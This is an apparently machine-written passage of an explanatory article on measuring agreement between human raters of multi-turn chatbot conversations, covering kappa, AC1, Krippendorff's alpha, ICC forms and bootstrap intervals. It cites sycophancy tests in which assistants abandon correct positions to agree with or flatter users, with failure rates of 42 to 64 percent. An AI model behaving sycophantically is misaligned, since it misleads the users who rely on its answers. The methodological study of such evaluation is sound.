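# Measuring agreement between human raters of multi-turn language-model conversations that cannot be repeated

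## Why agreement between raters is hard to define for a live conversation

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same judgments of the same things. Researchers check it when doctors read scans, when teachers mark essays and, more recently, when people score conversations with large language models. It is harder to check for live conversations because several raters must judge the same thing, and each live conversation happens only once, with one person.

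Measuring agreement normally relies on raters judging the same material, as a medical example shows. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) describes a study in which experts classed 33 recordings of fetal heart rate during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts chose the same class for 23 recordings, or 70%, and were one class apart on the other ten. The second expert called twelve recordings pathological, while the first called only six pathological. Part of their disagreement therefore came from a difference in severity, the statistical term for a rater's general tendency to score low or high. Readers can work this out from the table of results because both experts judged the same recordings.

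Vanbelle and colleagues also distinguish agreement from reliability, which many papers conflate. Agreement is how close the raters' scores are, while reliability is how well the scores distinguish the rated items despite error, so it depends on how much the items differ. If every recording in a sample were borderline, two experts could give similar scores to all of them and still fail to distinguish one recording from another. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports the same limit for outside readers of chatbot dialogues, where adding raters brings quickly shrinking gains and cannot compensate when the dialogues barely vary in the quality being rated.

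Inter-rater reliability differs from one rater's consistency over time, which researchers test by having the same person rate the same material twice. It also differs from validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Two raters who both mistake a confident tone for accuracy will agree closely, but their accuracy scores will be wrong.

### Why the same conversation does not happen twice

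A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe in *The Token Not Taken*, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token and adds it to the text the model uses to choose the next. In their toy example of a customer-service agent, the most likely of four options, looking up the order, has a probability of 0.64, and handing the case to a human has 0.20. So about one time in three the agent does something other than its most likely action, and the rest of the conversation follows from that action.

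Researchers can turn off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. The remaining variation comes from rounding, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends partly on which requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, those digits can determine which one the model picks.

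The user is another source of variation. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish static tests, where the researcher fixes the earlier turns in advance, from interactive ones, where the next user message depends on the model's latest reply. They write the interactive case as q(t+1) ~ P(· | h(t), r(t)), where the next input q comes from a probability distribution that depends on the history h and the latest reply r. To reproduce the first rater's conversation, a second rater would need to receive the same replies and think of the same things to say. The first rater could not reproduce it either, because they have already read the replies.

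Small differences early in a conversation tend to grow. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how much as part of a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them beyond what the evidence supports. A language model played the user, with the same persona and plan on every run. Each of three assistants went through 200 scenarios three times, and another model compared the transcripts in pairs. Of roughly 1,800 pairs, 2% were essentially the same conversation twice. In 38% of the pairs from the sycophancy scenarios, the assistant's behaviour differed on the point under test, for example by holding its position in one run and abandoning it in the other. The comparing model attributed 69% of the divergence to the simulated user, 21% to the assistant, and the rest to both. Its labels are rough and matched the benchmark's own pass/fail verdicts only loosely,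 but even if the true figure were several times higher than 2%, most pairs would still be different conversations.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) repeatedly gave models the same tasks, either in one message or in pieces over several turns. They measured the gap between good and bad runs as the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles of scores out of 100. For GPT-4o at temperature zero, the gap was about 3 points when the whole task came in one message. When the task came in pieces, the gap stayed at around 30 points even with the simulated user also at temperature zero. GPT-4o is long out of date, and the gap may well be smaller for current models. For four of the six tasks, the score depended on whether the final answer was correct, so scores can vary this much between runs even when raters don't disagree.

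Finally, the system itself may change between sessions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list what a provider can change without announcing it: the model's weights, its hidden instructions, its tools and search, and the routing of requests to models. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has referred to several versions of a model since May 2024. Fixing the random seed reduces variation within one version but cannot keep that version in service. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations about delusions and conspiracies with two ChatGPT models. They found that behaviour under one model name reversed completely between tests run two months apart through the same programming interface.

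The change can be much quicker than that. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every model's scores for presidential actions differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The extra difference was small, 0.08 to 0.20 points, and may come from updates, routing or new material on the web. Still, two raters who use the same chatbot a day apart may be talking to systems that behave differently.

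### Two raters, two chats and a gap of two points

Suppose rater A chats with a model and scores her conversation 4 out of 5, while rater B chats with the same model and scores his 2. They may not disagree, because they scored different conversations.

If raters A and B each hold their own conversation with a model, and A gives a 4 and B a 2, there are several possible reasons. A may be a more generous marker than B, with two conversations of equal quality. Or they may be equally strict, but B had the worse conversation because he put his question badly or the model went wrong in its first reply and never recovered. Or they may want different things, so that if both conversations were accurate and curt, A marks for accuracy while B marks for warmth. The two-point gap is the sum of the differences in severity, conversation quality and standards, and the size of each can't be worked out from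 the gap alone.

More ratings could settle them, if the raters were able to score each other's chats and then a third one that was warm but inaccurate:

| If the gap comes from | A scores B's chat | B scores A's chat | On the warm, inaccurate chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 2 | A scores higher than B |
| A worse conversation | 2 | 4 | They give the same score |
| Different standards | 4 | 2 | B scores higher than A |

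Having raters score each other's conversations shows whether the conversations differed in quality. It does not show whether a rater is harsh or just has different priorities. To distinguish these, the raters need to score the same set of conversations, and that set needs to include different kinds.

Statisticians call a design crossed when every rater judges every conversation, and nested when each rater judges only their own. Mixtures are common. *Preliminary testing of the reliability and feasibility of SAGE*, in which raters scored documents about health policy, describes its design as neither fully crossed nor fully nested. Live conversations are nested by nature, and recruiting more raters does not change this. If a thousand raters each score one chat of their own, every score still mixes the effect of the rater with the effect of the conversation. Asking each rater to hold several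 chats helps somewhat, since a harsh rater will be harsh in all of them. But a rater who writes clear questions will also get better conversations every time, and their high scores will look the same as those of a lenient rater.

This problem arose in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), where workers chatted with a system on a topic of their choice and rated their own conversation. The researchers then compared pairs of workers and attributed some of the disagreement to legitimate differences between chats on different topics, but the ratings alone could not show how much.

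### What a rater scores

What raters can agree about depends on the rating format. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares several formats. In one, a worker chats with a model and marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting (or none of these), then rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. The marks on single replies are turn-level ratings, and the final scores are dialogue-level ratings. Averaging a model's scores over many conversations gives a system-level result. These are all participant ratings because the rater took part in the conversation. Someone who only reads, hears or watches the finished conversation gives a reader rating.

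The same comparison also includes a pairwise format, in which a worker looks at two separate conversations and picks the better speaker. This avoids the problem of differing severity, since a harsh rater and a generous one can pick the same winner. It doesn't reduce the effect of luck, because each conversation is still a single run that could have gone differently.

Measured agreement also depends on the level at which scores are compared. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade each reply for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, pushback and referring the user to outside help. The correlation between the graders was 0.41 across the separate behaviours and 0.52 for the combined positive and negative scores, although the graders and replies were the same. Presumably some of their disagreements were about which label fitted a reply, and those disappear when the labels are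 combined.

Many studies now use a model judge, a language model that scores transcripts in place of human raters or alongside them. In their sycophancy test, Pulipaka and colleagues compared their judge with three human annotators using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 between the judge and the annotators' median score, and 0.60 among the annotators themselves. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the median of three people's scores is more stable than any one person's.

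### Three questions behind one word

"Reliability" in this field can mean that raters agree about one conversation, that another conversation with the same system would get the same score, or that a repeat of the whole study would rank the systems in the same order. *FIGS* is unusual in reporting numbers on all three, and they support different conclusions about reliability.

The human annotators showed only fair agreement on individual conversations. On a four-point scale, they gave the same score a little over half the time and were within one point of each other more than nine times in ten.

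When Pulipaka and colleagues reran a scenario with the same assistant, the pass/fail verdict changed in 29% of pairs for sycophancy and 23% for emotional support. Some of this could be due to inconsistency in the model judge rather than changes in the conversation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, separated the two sources for its own system and found that the judge added very little variation, though it used a different judge on a different task.

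Yet the three assistants ranked in the same order in every repeat, and their sycophancy failure rates moved by only 3 to 5 points. If each scenario is like a coin with its own bias, averaging over a hundred scenarios gives a fairly steady rate even though each result is unpredictable. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated that, under this model, the sycophancy rate would have a standard deviation of about 4 points across repeats, and the variation they observed was no larger. The ranking was also easy to reproduce because the assistants' failure rates were well separated, at 42%, 55% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios on the full benchmark. A repeat could easily reverse the order of assistants only a few points apart, and the researchers advise caution about such gaps.

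A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Two readers can agree completely about a transcript that the model would never produce again. A ranking of systems can be stable even when raters agree poorly about individual chats, provided there are enough chats and the raters' errors do not all favour the same system.

Researchers have responded to the problem in four ways. Some save the conversation and have several people read it. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a second worker rated 100 of the 400 stored conversations. Some let each rater hold a conversation, then repeat the whole study with new conversations to see whether the systems rank in the same order, as *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* did. Others, as in *EVA-Bench*, rerun each conversation under fixed conditions, often with a simulated user, and work out how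 much of the spread in scores comes from the scenario, the run and the judge. And some keep every rater's scores separate because they see disagreement as information about how people differ, which averaging would lose.

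## The agreement statistics and what each one assumes

Researchers usually summarize the agreement between raters as a single number, where 1 is perfect agreement. Different formulas for that number can give very different results for the same labels. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for social bias and had three people label the same replies as biased or unbiased. Their agreement was 0.35 by one common formula and 0.76 by another.

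All the formulas need ratings of the same item from at least two people, so they work for saved transcripts but not for live conversations with a single rater.

### Percent agreement and the kappas

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It needs no assumptions about how raters behave, but it is hard to interpret because raters agree on some items by chance. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate how often this happens. Two raters who each say yes to a random half of the items will agree on about 50% of them, and two who each say yes to a random 90% will agree on about 82%. So 80% agreement is a decent result when the labels are evenly split. It is the lowest possible result when both raters say yes to 90% of items, because each says no to only 10% and they can therefore disagree on at most 20%.

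Chance-corrected coefficients adjust for this with the formula

coefficient = (P − C) / (1 − C)

where P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as C, and negative if they agree less than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate C.

For Cohen's kappa, C is how often two raters would agree if each used the labels at their own usual rates but ignored the transcripts' content. If one rater labels a share a of the transcripts unsafe and the other labels a share b unsafe, then C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With more than two labels, multiply the two raters' rates for each label and add the products to get C. The formula applies when the same two people rate every transcript.

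Scott's pi uses the average of the two rates, m = (a + b)/2, for both raters, so C = m² + (1 − m)². As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains, this assumes that both raters use any given label equally often, while Cohen's kappa allows their rates to differ.

Cohen's kappa can be higher when two raters differ in severity, meaning how readily they call a transcript unsafe. Suppose two raters agree that 35 of 100 transcripts are unsafe and 35 are safe, and disagree on the other 30. If each rater calls 15 of those 30 unsafe, kappa and pi are both 0.40. If the first rater calls all 30 unsafe and the second calls them all safe, pi is still 0.40 but kappa rises to 0.45, because raters who differ this much in severity would agree less often by chance. Anyone reporting Cohen's kappa should therefore also report how often each rater used each label.

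Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two raters. P is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over items, and C is the sum of the squared overall rates of the labels. Each item needs the same number of ratings, but different items can have different raters. Hida and colleagues report agreement of 0.74, which fits the share of replies that all three people labelled the same way. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so adding a third of the remaining 26% gives a pairwise agreement of about 0.83. The formula turns this pairwise figure into a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35.

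None of these coefficients makes any distinction between a near miss and a wide one, which is a problem for ordered scores. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 would count as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa solves this by giving larger gaps more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses the weights for a weighted kappa. Linear weights count the steps between two scores, and quadratic weights square that number, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Weighting suits scores like those of Pulipaka and colleagues' annotators, who mostly disagreed by one point. The choice of weights can change the result a lot, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researcher reports the weights.

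### Krippendorff's alpha and missing ratings

Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the data, regardless of item. Like Scott's pi, alpha treats raters as interchangeable. With two raters and a large number of unordered labels, the two coefficients are almost identical.

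The researcher picks a distance to suit the data. For unordered labels, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For scores with equal steps, it is the squared difference between the two ratings. For ranks, it depends on how many ratings lie between them. For quantities with a true zero, such as a count of errors, it depends on their difference relative to their sum. The package *krippendorffsalpha* includes all four distances and lets users write their own.

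Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters, any type of scale, small samples and incomplete data (Krippendorff, 2021, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*). For example, if three raters score 15 transcripts from 1 to 4 but skip many of them, there might be only 12 transcripts with two or more scores. Alpha uses all the scores from those 12, which in this example is 26 out of a possible 45. It is 0.69 if the scores are treated as unordered labels. It rises to 0.81 if they are treated as equally spaced, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring scores.

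This makes alpha convenient for crowdsourced work, where raters come and go, but it does not help with live conversations. The calculation excludes any transcript with only one score because there is no second score to compare it with, so alpha cannot be calculated if every conversation has a single rater.

### When one label is rare

Most conversations with a chatbot are harmless, so the label safety evaluators look for is usually rare. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts and both call 90 of them safe and 2 unsafe. Of the remaining eight, each rater calls a different four unsafe. They agree on 92 transcripts, and each has called 6% unsafe. Chance agreement is therefore 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If the raters had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe transcripts, and disagreed on the other eight in the same way, chance agreement would have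 been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Only one says unsafe | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 4 each | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 4 each | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 88 | 0 | 6 each | 0.88 | −0.06 | 0.86 |

Real studies often fall between the top two rows. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had two annotators check 200 simulated conversations for "echoing", where one speaker slips into the other's role. Agreement was again 0.92, but kappa was 0.72. Together, these figures imply that the annotators saw echoing in about one conversation in six.

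For a safety evaluator, the 92% agreement in the rare-label example is not very informative, because raters who each flagged a random 6% of transcripts would have agreed on 89%. The kappa of 0.29 means that the raters' agreement was 29% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. The counts are easier to understand. Each rater flagged six transcripts, only two of which the other also flagged. An evaluator therefore can't rely on one rater's flags to identify the unsafe conversations. Both raters give the same overall rate of 6%, which may be all the evaluator needs, but they mostly flagged different transcripts and both could be wrong.

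AC1, the last column of the table, is the best-known alternative. Gwet (2008) proposed it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* as a remedy for low kappas of this kind. Gwet assumes that a rater who knows the right label gives it, and that a rater who doesn't know picks one of the two labels at random, with equal probability. Only these random ratings can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe which ratings are random, so Gwet estimates their share as 4m(1 − m), where m is the raters' average rate of using one of the two labels. The estimate is 1 when the raters use the labels equally often, and close to 0 when they nearly always use the same one. Half of the random ratings lead to agreement, so C = 2m(1 − m). For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives C as the sum of m(1 − m) over the labels, divided by K − 1.

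In the example, C is only 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91.

The argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall even when the raters are no less accurate. Suppose two raters each have a 95% chance of labelling any transcript correctly, whether it is safe or unsafe, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90% of transcripts regardless of how many are unsafe, but by Gwet's formulas their kappa is 0.81 if half of the transcripts are unsafe and 0.25 if only 2% are. The lower figure would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the raters are skilled. With 2% of transcripts unsafe, AC1 for the same raters is 0.89.

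Vach and Gerke mainly object to AC1's baseline, 2m(1 − m), which is how often two independent raters with the same rates would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is why it rises as a label becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. AC1 can also be high when raters flag transcripts at random. Two raters who each flag a random 6% of transcripts get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.87. In the bottom row of the table, the raters never flag the same transcript, which is the worst possible result, and AC1 is still 0.86.

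Gwet also shows that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke point out that the "true" agreement in that comparison comes from the same coin-toss model. The model seems especially doubtful for safety work, because a rater who has just read fifty harmless transcripts and is unsure about the next one will probably call it safe rather than guess at random.

Even the example Gwet uses to show that kappa-type coefficients fail can be read in their favor. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd. But one rater gave the rare label to two people and the other gave it to five, with none in common, so the negative coefficient would be a fair warning if that label were "unsafe".

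The raters who are right 95% of the time have a similar problem. When 2% of transcripts are unsafe, each rater flags about seven in every hundred, and fewer than two of those are unsafe. The raters are as skilled as before, but their flags are much less useful, and the fall in kappa reflects that. For a safety evaluator, kappa and the counts for the rare label are therefore a better summary than AC1, which, if reported, belongs beside them.

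Hida and colleagues made the opposite choice, putting AC1 in the main text because the labels were imbalanced, and the kappas in an appendix. Their model judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the human majority on 79% of replies, with an AC1 of 0.70 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.31. The study's bias rates come from that judge, so the low kappa is a reason for caution about its verdicts on individual replies, though a newer judge might do better.

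Researchers can also raise kappa by selecting transcripts so that about half are unsafe. This gives more evidence about how raters handle the difficult cases, but the kappa then applies to the selected set, not to everyday conversations.

### Intraclass correlation for numerical scores

For numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six forms, and the choice among them matters a great deal, as the paper's example shows. In that example, reprinted in the handbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation*, four raters each score the same six subjects. Rater 1 gives 9, 6, 8, 7, 10 and 6, while Rater 2 gives 2, 1, 4, 1, 5 and 2.

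Rater 1 scores every subject at least four points higher than rater 2, averaging 7.67 against 2.5, but the Pearson correlation between them is 0.75. Calculating the correlation involves subtracting each rater's own average, so a constant difference in severity does not affect it. It measures only whether the two raters' scores rise and fall together, which they mostly do. If the subjects were chatbot conversations and the pass mark were 6, rater 1 would pass all six and rater 2 would pass none.

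The ICC forms treat severity in different ways. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* gives the usual model for raters who all score the same items:

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + error

The item effect is how good the item is, the rater effect is how generous the rater is, and the error is everything else. In the example, their variances are about 2.6 for items, 5.2 for raters and 1.0 for error, so more than half of the spread in scores comes from differences in how generous the raters are.

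ICC(2,1) is the subject variance divided by the sum of the subject, rater and residual variances. It suits a study in which the same raters score every item and are treated as a sample from a larger pool. Differences in severity between raters lower the coefficient, because other raters from the pool could be harsher or more generous.

ICC(3,1) leaves rater variance out of the denominator. It assumes that these raters are the only ones of interest, and it measures consistency, which is whether they put the items in the same order with similar gaps between scores. *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* used it to check whether people's responses to pain kept the same relative positions on two days.

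ICC(1,1) is for studies in which each item has its own set of raters. The rater effect can't be separated from residual error in this design, so both count as error.

Statisticians calculate these from the mean squares of an analysis of variance, which splits the spread in a set of numbers into parts. With n items and k raters, BMS measures the spread between the items' averages, JMS the spread between the raters' averages, and WMS the spread among the scores for the same item. EMS is what remains of that last spread after removing differences in the raters' severity. In the example, BMS is 11.24, JMS is 32.49, WMS is 6.26 and EMS is 1.02.

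| Design | One rating | Result | Average of k ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different raters for each item, ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)WMS) | 0.17 | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 0.44 |
| Same raters, standing for a larger pool, ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.29 | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.62 |
| Same raters, severity ignored, ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS) | 0.71 | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 0.91 |

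The same 24 scores can yield ICCs from 0.17 to 0.91, so a reader can't properly interpret "an ICC of 0.91" unless the paper names the form. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all three single-rating forms whenever the same raters scored everything. If the three are nearly equal, the raters don't differ much in severity. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), the raters do differ in severity, and ICC(1,1) is misleading.

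ICC(3,1) is reasonable when one panel reads transcripts from every chatbot and only the ranking matters, because a harsh reader then lowers all of the scores equally. ICC(2,1) is the better choice when different people rate different chatbots or the scores have to meet a fixed standard, because a rater's severity then affects the outcome. Participant ratings nearly always fall into the second case, since each person usually tries only one or a few of the systems.

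The averaged forms follow from the single-rating forms by the Spearman-Brown formula. If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For the four raters, 0.29 becomes (4 × 0.29) / (1 + 3 × 0.29) = 0.62. The formula assumes that additional raters are like the existing ones and that their errors are independent. If all the raters overvalue long answers, averaging their ratings does not reduce that error.

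A large enough panel can make almost any rating task look reliable. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 players of a rating game scored the same six items for accuracy. ICC(2,1), which estimates the reliability of a single rater's scores, was 0.31, while ICC(3,k), which estimates the reliability of the panel's average, was 0.99. Nearly all of that gap comes from averaging 265 scores, so the 0.99 applies only to averages over a panel of that size. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of nine would be enough to reach 0.80.

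For conversations, a larger panel of readers gives a more reliable score for one transcript, but the next conversation could still go differently.

### Turns, conversations and confidence intervals

Agreement figures are estimates, and they can be very rough when a label is rare. In the example where the raters agreed on 90 safe and 2 unsafe transcripts, each rater used the unsafe label only six times, so a hundred transcripts are too few to measure agreement on it. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa from about −0.07 to 0.65. If both raters had called one of the eight split transcripts unsafe, kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29.

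Labelling individual turns yields more labels from the same number of conversations. Hida and colleagues' annotators, for example, labelled 125 replies from 25 conversations. But replies from one conversation are not independent evidence, because they share a topic, a user and a history. A rater who misunderstands the user's situation at the start may mislabel everything that follows.

A common approximation of the effective sample size divides the total number of turns by 1 + (t − 1)r, where t is the number of turns per conversation and r is the correlation between turns of the same conversation. With five turns per conversation and an r of 0.3, 125 turns carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. The correlation may be lower in this study, where long runs of biased replies were rare, but formulas that assume independent items usually give too narrow an interval.

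The remedy is to resample whole conversations, using a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw conversations at random from the data, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each conversation drawn, include all of its turns and every rater's labels for them.
3. Calculate the agreement coefficient for this new set.
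4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Resampling single turns instead of whole conversations would break up the conversations and bring back the assumption that turns are independent. Hida and colleagues resampled whole dialogues to get confidence intervals for the share of dialogues containing bias, and the same procedure works for kappa, alpha or an ICC. It also avoids a common mistake with Fleiss' kappa, which is to compute confidence intervals from the variance formula in several software packages, including SPSS. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the formula is not valid for this purpose.

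Rare labels remain a problem with the bootstrap. If only 2 of 100 transcripts have an "unsafe" label from both raters, about 13% of the resampled sets will contain neither transcript, and kappa in those sets will be zero or slightly negative.

The interval also covers only the uncertainty from sampling conversations. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing raters, which Gwet (2008) observes was missing from the variance estimates in use at the time, in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*. Resampling does little to help when there are only three raters, because three people are too few to show how much raters in general vary. The interval also doesn't show how results would differ if the same scenarios ran again and produced new conversations, a limitation Hida and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

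### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often compare a coefficient with a threshold and describe the agreement as "substantial" or "acceptable". These thresholds are conventions. The most common labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guide.

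The thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Researchers there customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Cicchetti proposed the threshold of 0.75 for "excellent" in clinical psychology in 1994, for both kappa and the ICC, and other fields have adopted it. *Reliability and agreement of the IsoKai isokinetic lift test*, for example, applied it to a strength test for army recruits. In 2016, Koo and Li suggested stricter limits for the ICC, with "good" starting at 0.75 and "excellent" at 0.90.

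A value of 0.45 is moderate by Landis and Koch's labels, fair by Cicchetti's, poor by Koo and Li's, and too low to use by the customary cutoff for alpha. Landis and Koch's labels are especially unsuitable for AC1, because two raters who flag transcripts at random can get an AC1 of 0.87, which would count as almost perfect.

A better approach is to base the minimum acceptable agreement on how much harm a mistake would do. If a single rating decides whether to report a conversation to a crisis team, a kappa of 0.6 may be far too low. The same kappa may be enough for comparing two chatbots over a thousand conversations, provided the raters' errors don't favour one of them.

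### When no two raters share a conversation

Krippendorff requires reliability data to come from repeating the process that produced the original data. A second reader can do this exactly for reader ratings, because the process is reading a transcript. For participant ratings, the process includes having the conversation, which a second participant can't repeat exactly.

Psychiatrists have long worked with a similar problem. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), clinicians interviewed 67 patients twice, four to six weeks apart, to diagnose personality disorders. Each patient's two interviews were different conversations, but the diagnosis is supposed to be stable over a few weeks, so the researchers could treat the patient as the item and compare the diagnoses.

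In a chatbot study, the nearest equivalent to the patient is the system or the scenario. If several people each chat with the same ten systems and score their own chats, a researcher can enter the systems as items and compute an ICC. This usefully estimates how much of the spread in scores comes from differences between the systems. But it doesn't measure agreement between raters about a conversation, because differences between the chats also lower it, and a chatbot's behaviour can vary far more between chats than a personality disorder does between interviews.

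Cross-replication kappa compares the labels from separate runs of a study, and generalizability theory divides the variance in scores among its sources. Both methods need some repetition in the study design, so neither helps when each person scores one conversation that nobody else reads.

| Data | Who rated what | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels | The same two people rated every transcript | Cohen's kappa, with each rater's label counts |
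| Unordered labels | Equal numbers of ratings per transcript, possibly from different people | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered scores with few levels | The same two people rated every transcript | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Any type of scale, with ratings missing | At least two ratings for most transcripts | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that fits the scale |
| A rare label, such as "unsafe" | At least two ratings per transcript | Counts of agreement on the rare label, and kappa with its interval |
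| Numerical scores | Different people rated each transcript, at least two per transcript | ICC(1,1) |
| Numerical scores, where severity matters | The same people rated every transcript | ICC(2,1) |
| Numerical scores, where only relative positions matter | The same people rated every transcript and will do all later rating | ICC(3,1) |
| Averages of k ratings per transcript | Any of the three ICC designs | The matching averaged form: ICC(1,k), ICC(2,k) or ICC(3,k) |
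| Labels for single turns | At least two people rated the same turns | The coefficient that fits the labels, with an interval from resampling whole conversations |
| Participant ratings | Each person rated only their own conversation | None of these measures rater agreement |

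## The case for having several people read the same transcript

When a conversation can't be repeated, many researchers save it and ask several people to read the transcript. Because they all read the same words, any difference in their scores must come from the readers rather than the conversation. On this view, a score from someone who held a different chat doesn't measure the first chat, and two people can agree or disagree only about a saved transcript.

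A transcript also allows controls that are hard to apply to live chats. Researchers can hide the model's name, give the same readers conversations from every system so that differences in readers' strictness don't favour any of them, and go back to the exact reply in dispute. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, three doctoral students rated replies independently, and the researchers then discussed the largest disagreements with them and a domain expert. If each student had rated only their own chat, they would have had no common reply to discuss.

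### How a transcript study works

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* introduced a method called ABC-Eval and tested it against the usual rating formats. 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots, on any topic they liked. Then 125 experienced workers from an annotation company rated the transcripts, with software assigning a random conversation each time a worker logged in to a task. A second worker rated a random 100 of the transcripts, and the agreement figures come from those. Rating only a quarter of the transcripts twice saves money, and the other 300 still count towards each chatbot's scores.

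Researchers must also choose the unit that readers judge. ABC-Eval readers marked each chatbot reply for 16 specific behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier statement or ignoring what the user had just said. For comparison, readers also judged eight general qualities, including relevance and engagingness, in three ways: scoring each reply from 1 to 5, scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and picking the better of two conversations. Smaller units give more judgments per transcript but take longer. The final set of behaviour labels took about 15 minutes per conversation and reply-by-reply scoring took about 20, while scoring the conversation as a whole took less than three.

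Agreement depends partly on how much of the conversation readers can see. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed more about a reply when they could also see the user's next message. An annoyed answer from the user presumably helps readers notice a problem they would otherwise miss.

Before marking behaviours, ABC-Eval's readers practised on three conversations with known answers. After each one, they saw their mistakes explained, and those who made too many on the third could not continue. The researchers then used the first and second ratings of each conversation to compute Krippendorff's alpha for every label, with bootstrap confidence intervals. Anyone who plans to settle disagreements by discussion should compute agreement first, because discussion makes the scores more similar.

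Finding readers can be harder than finding people to chat. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) reports that students were happy to hold the conversations, but several attempts to recruit students to read these transcripts attracted little interest. ABC-Eval's researchers also tried using students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but too few students took part and too few workers passed the training. The study's agreement figures therefore describe a selected group of readers, and a typical crowd might agree less.

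### Specific behaviours and general qualities

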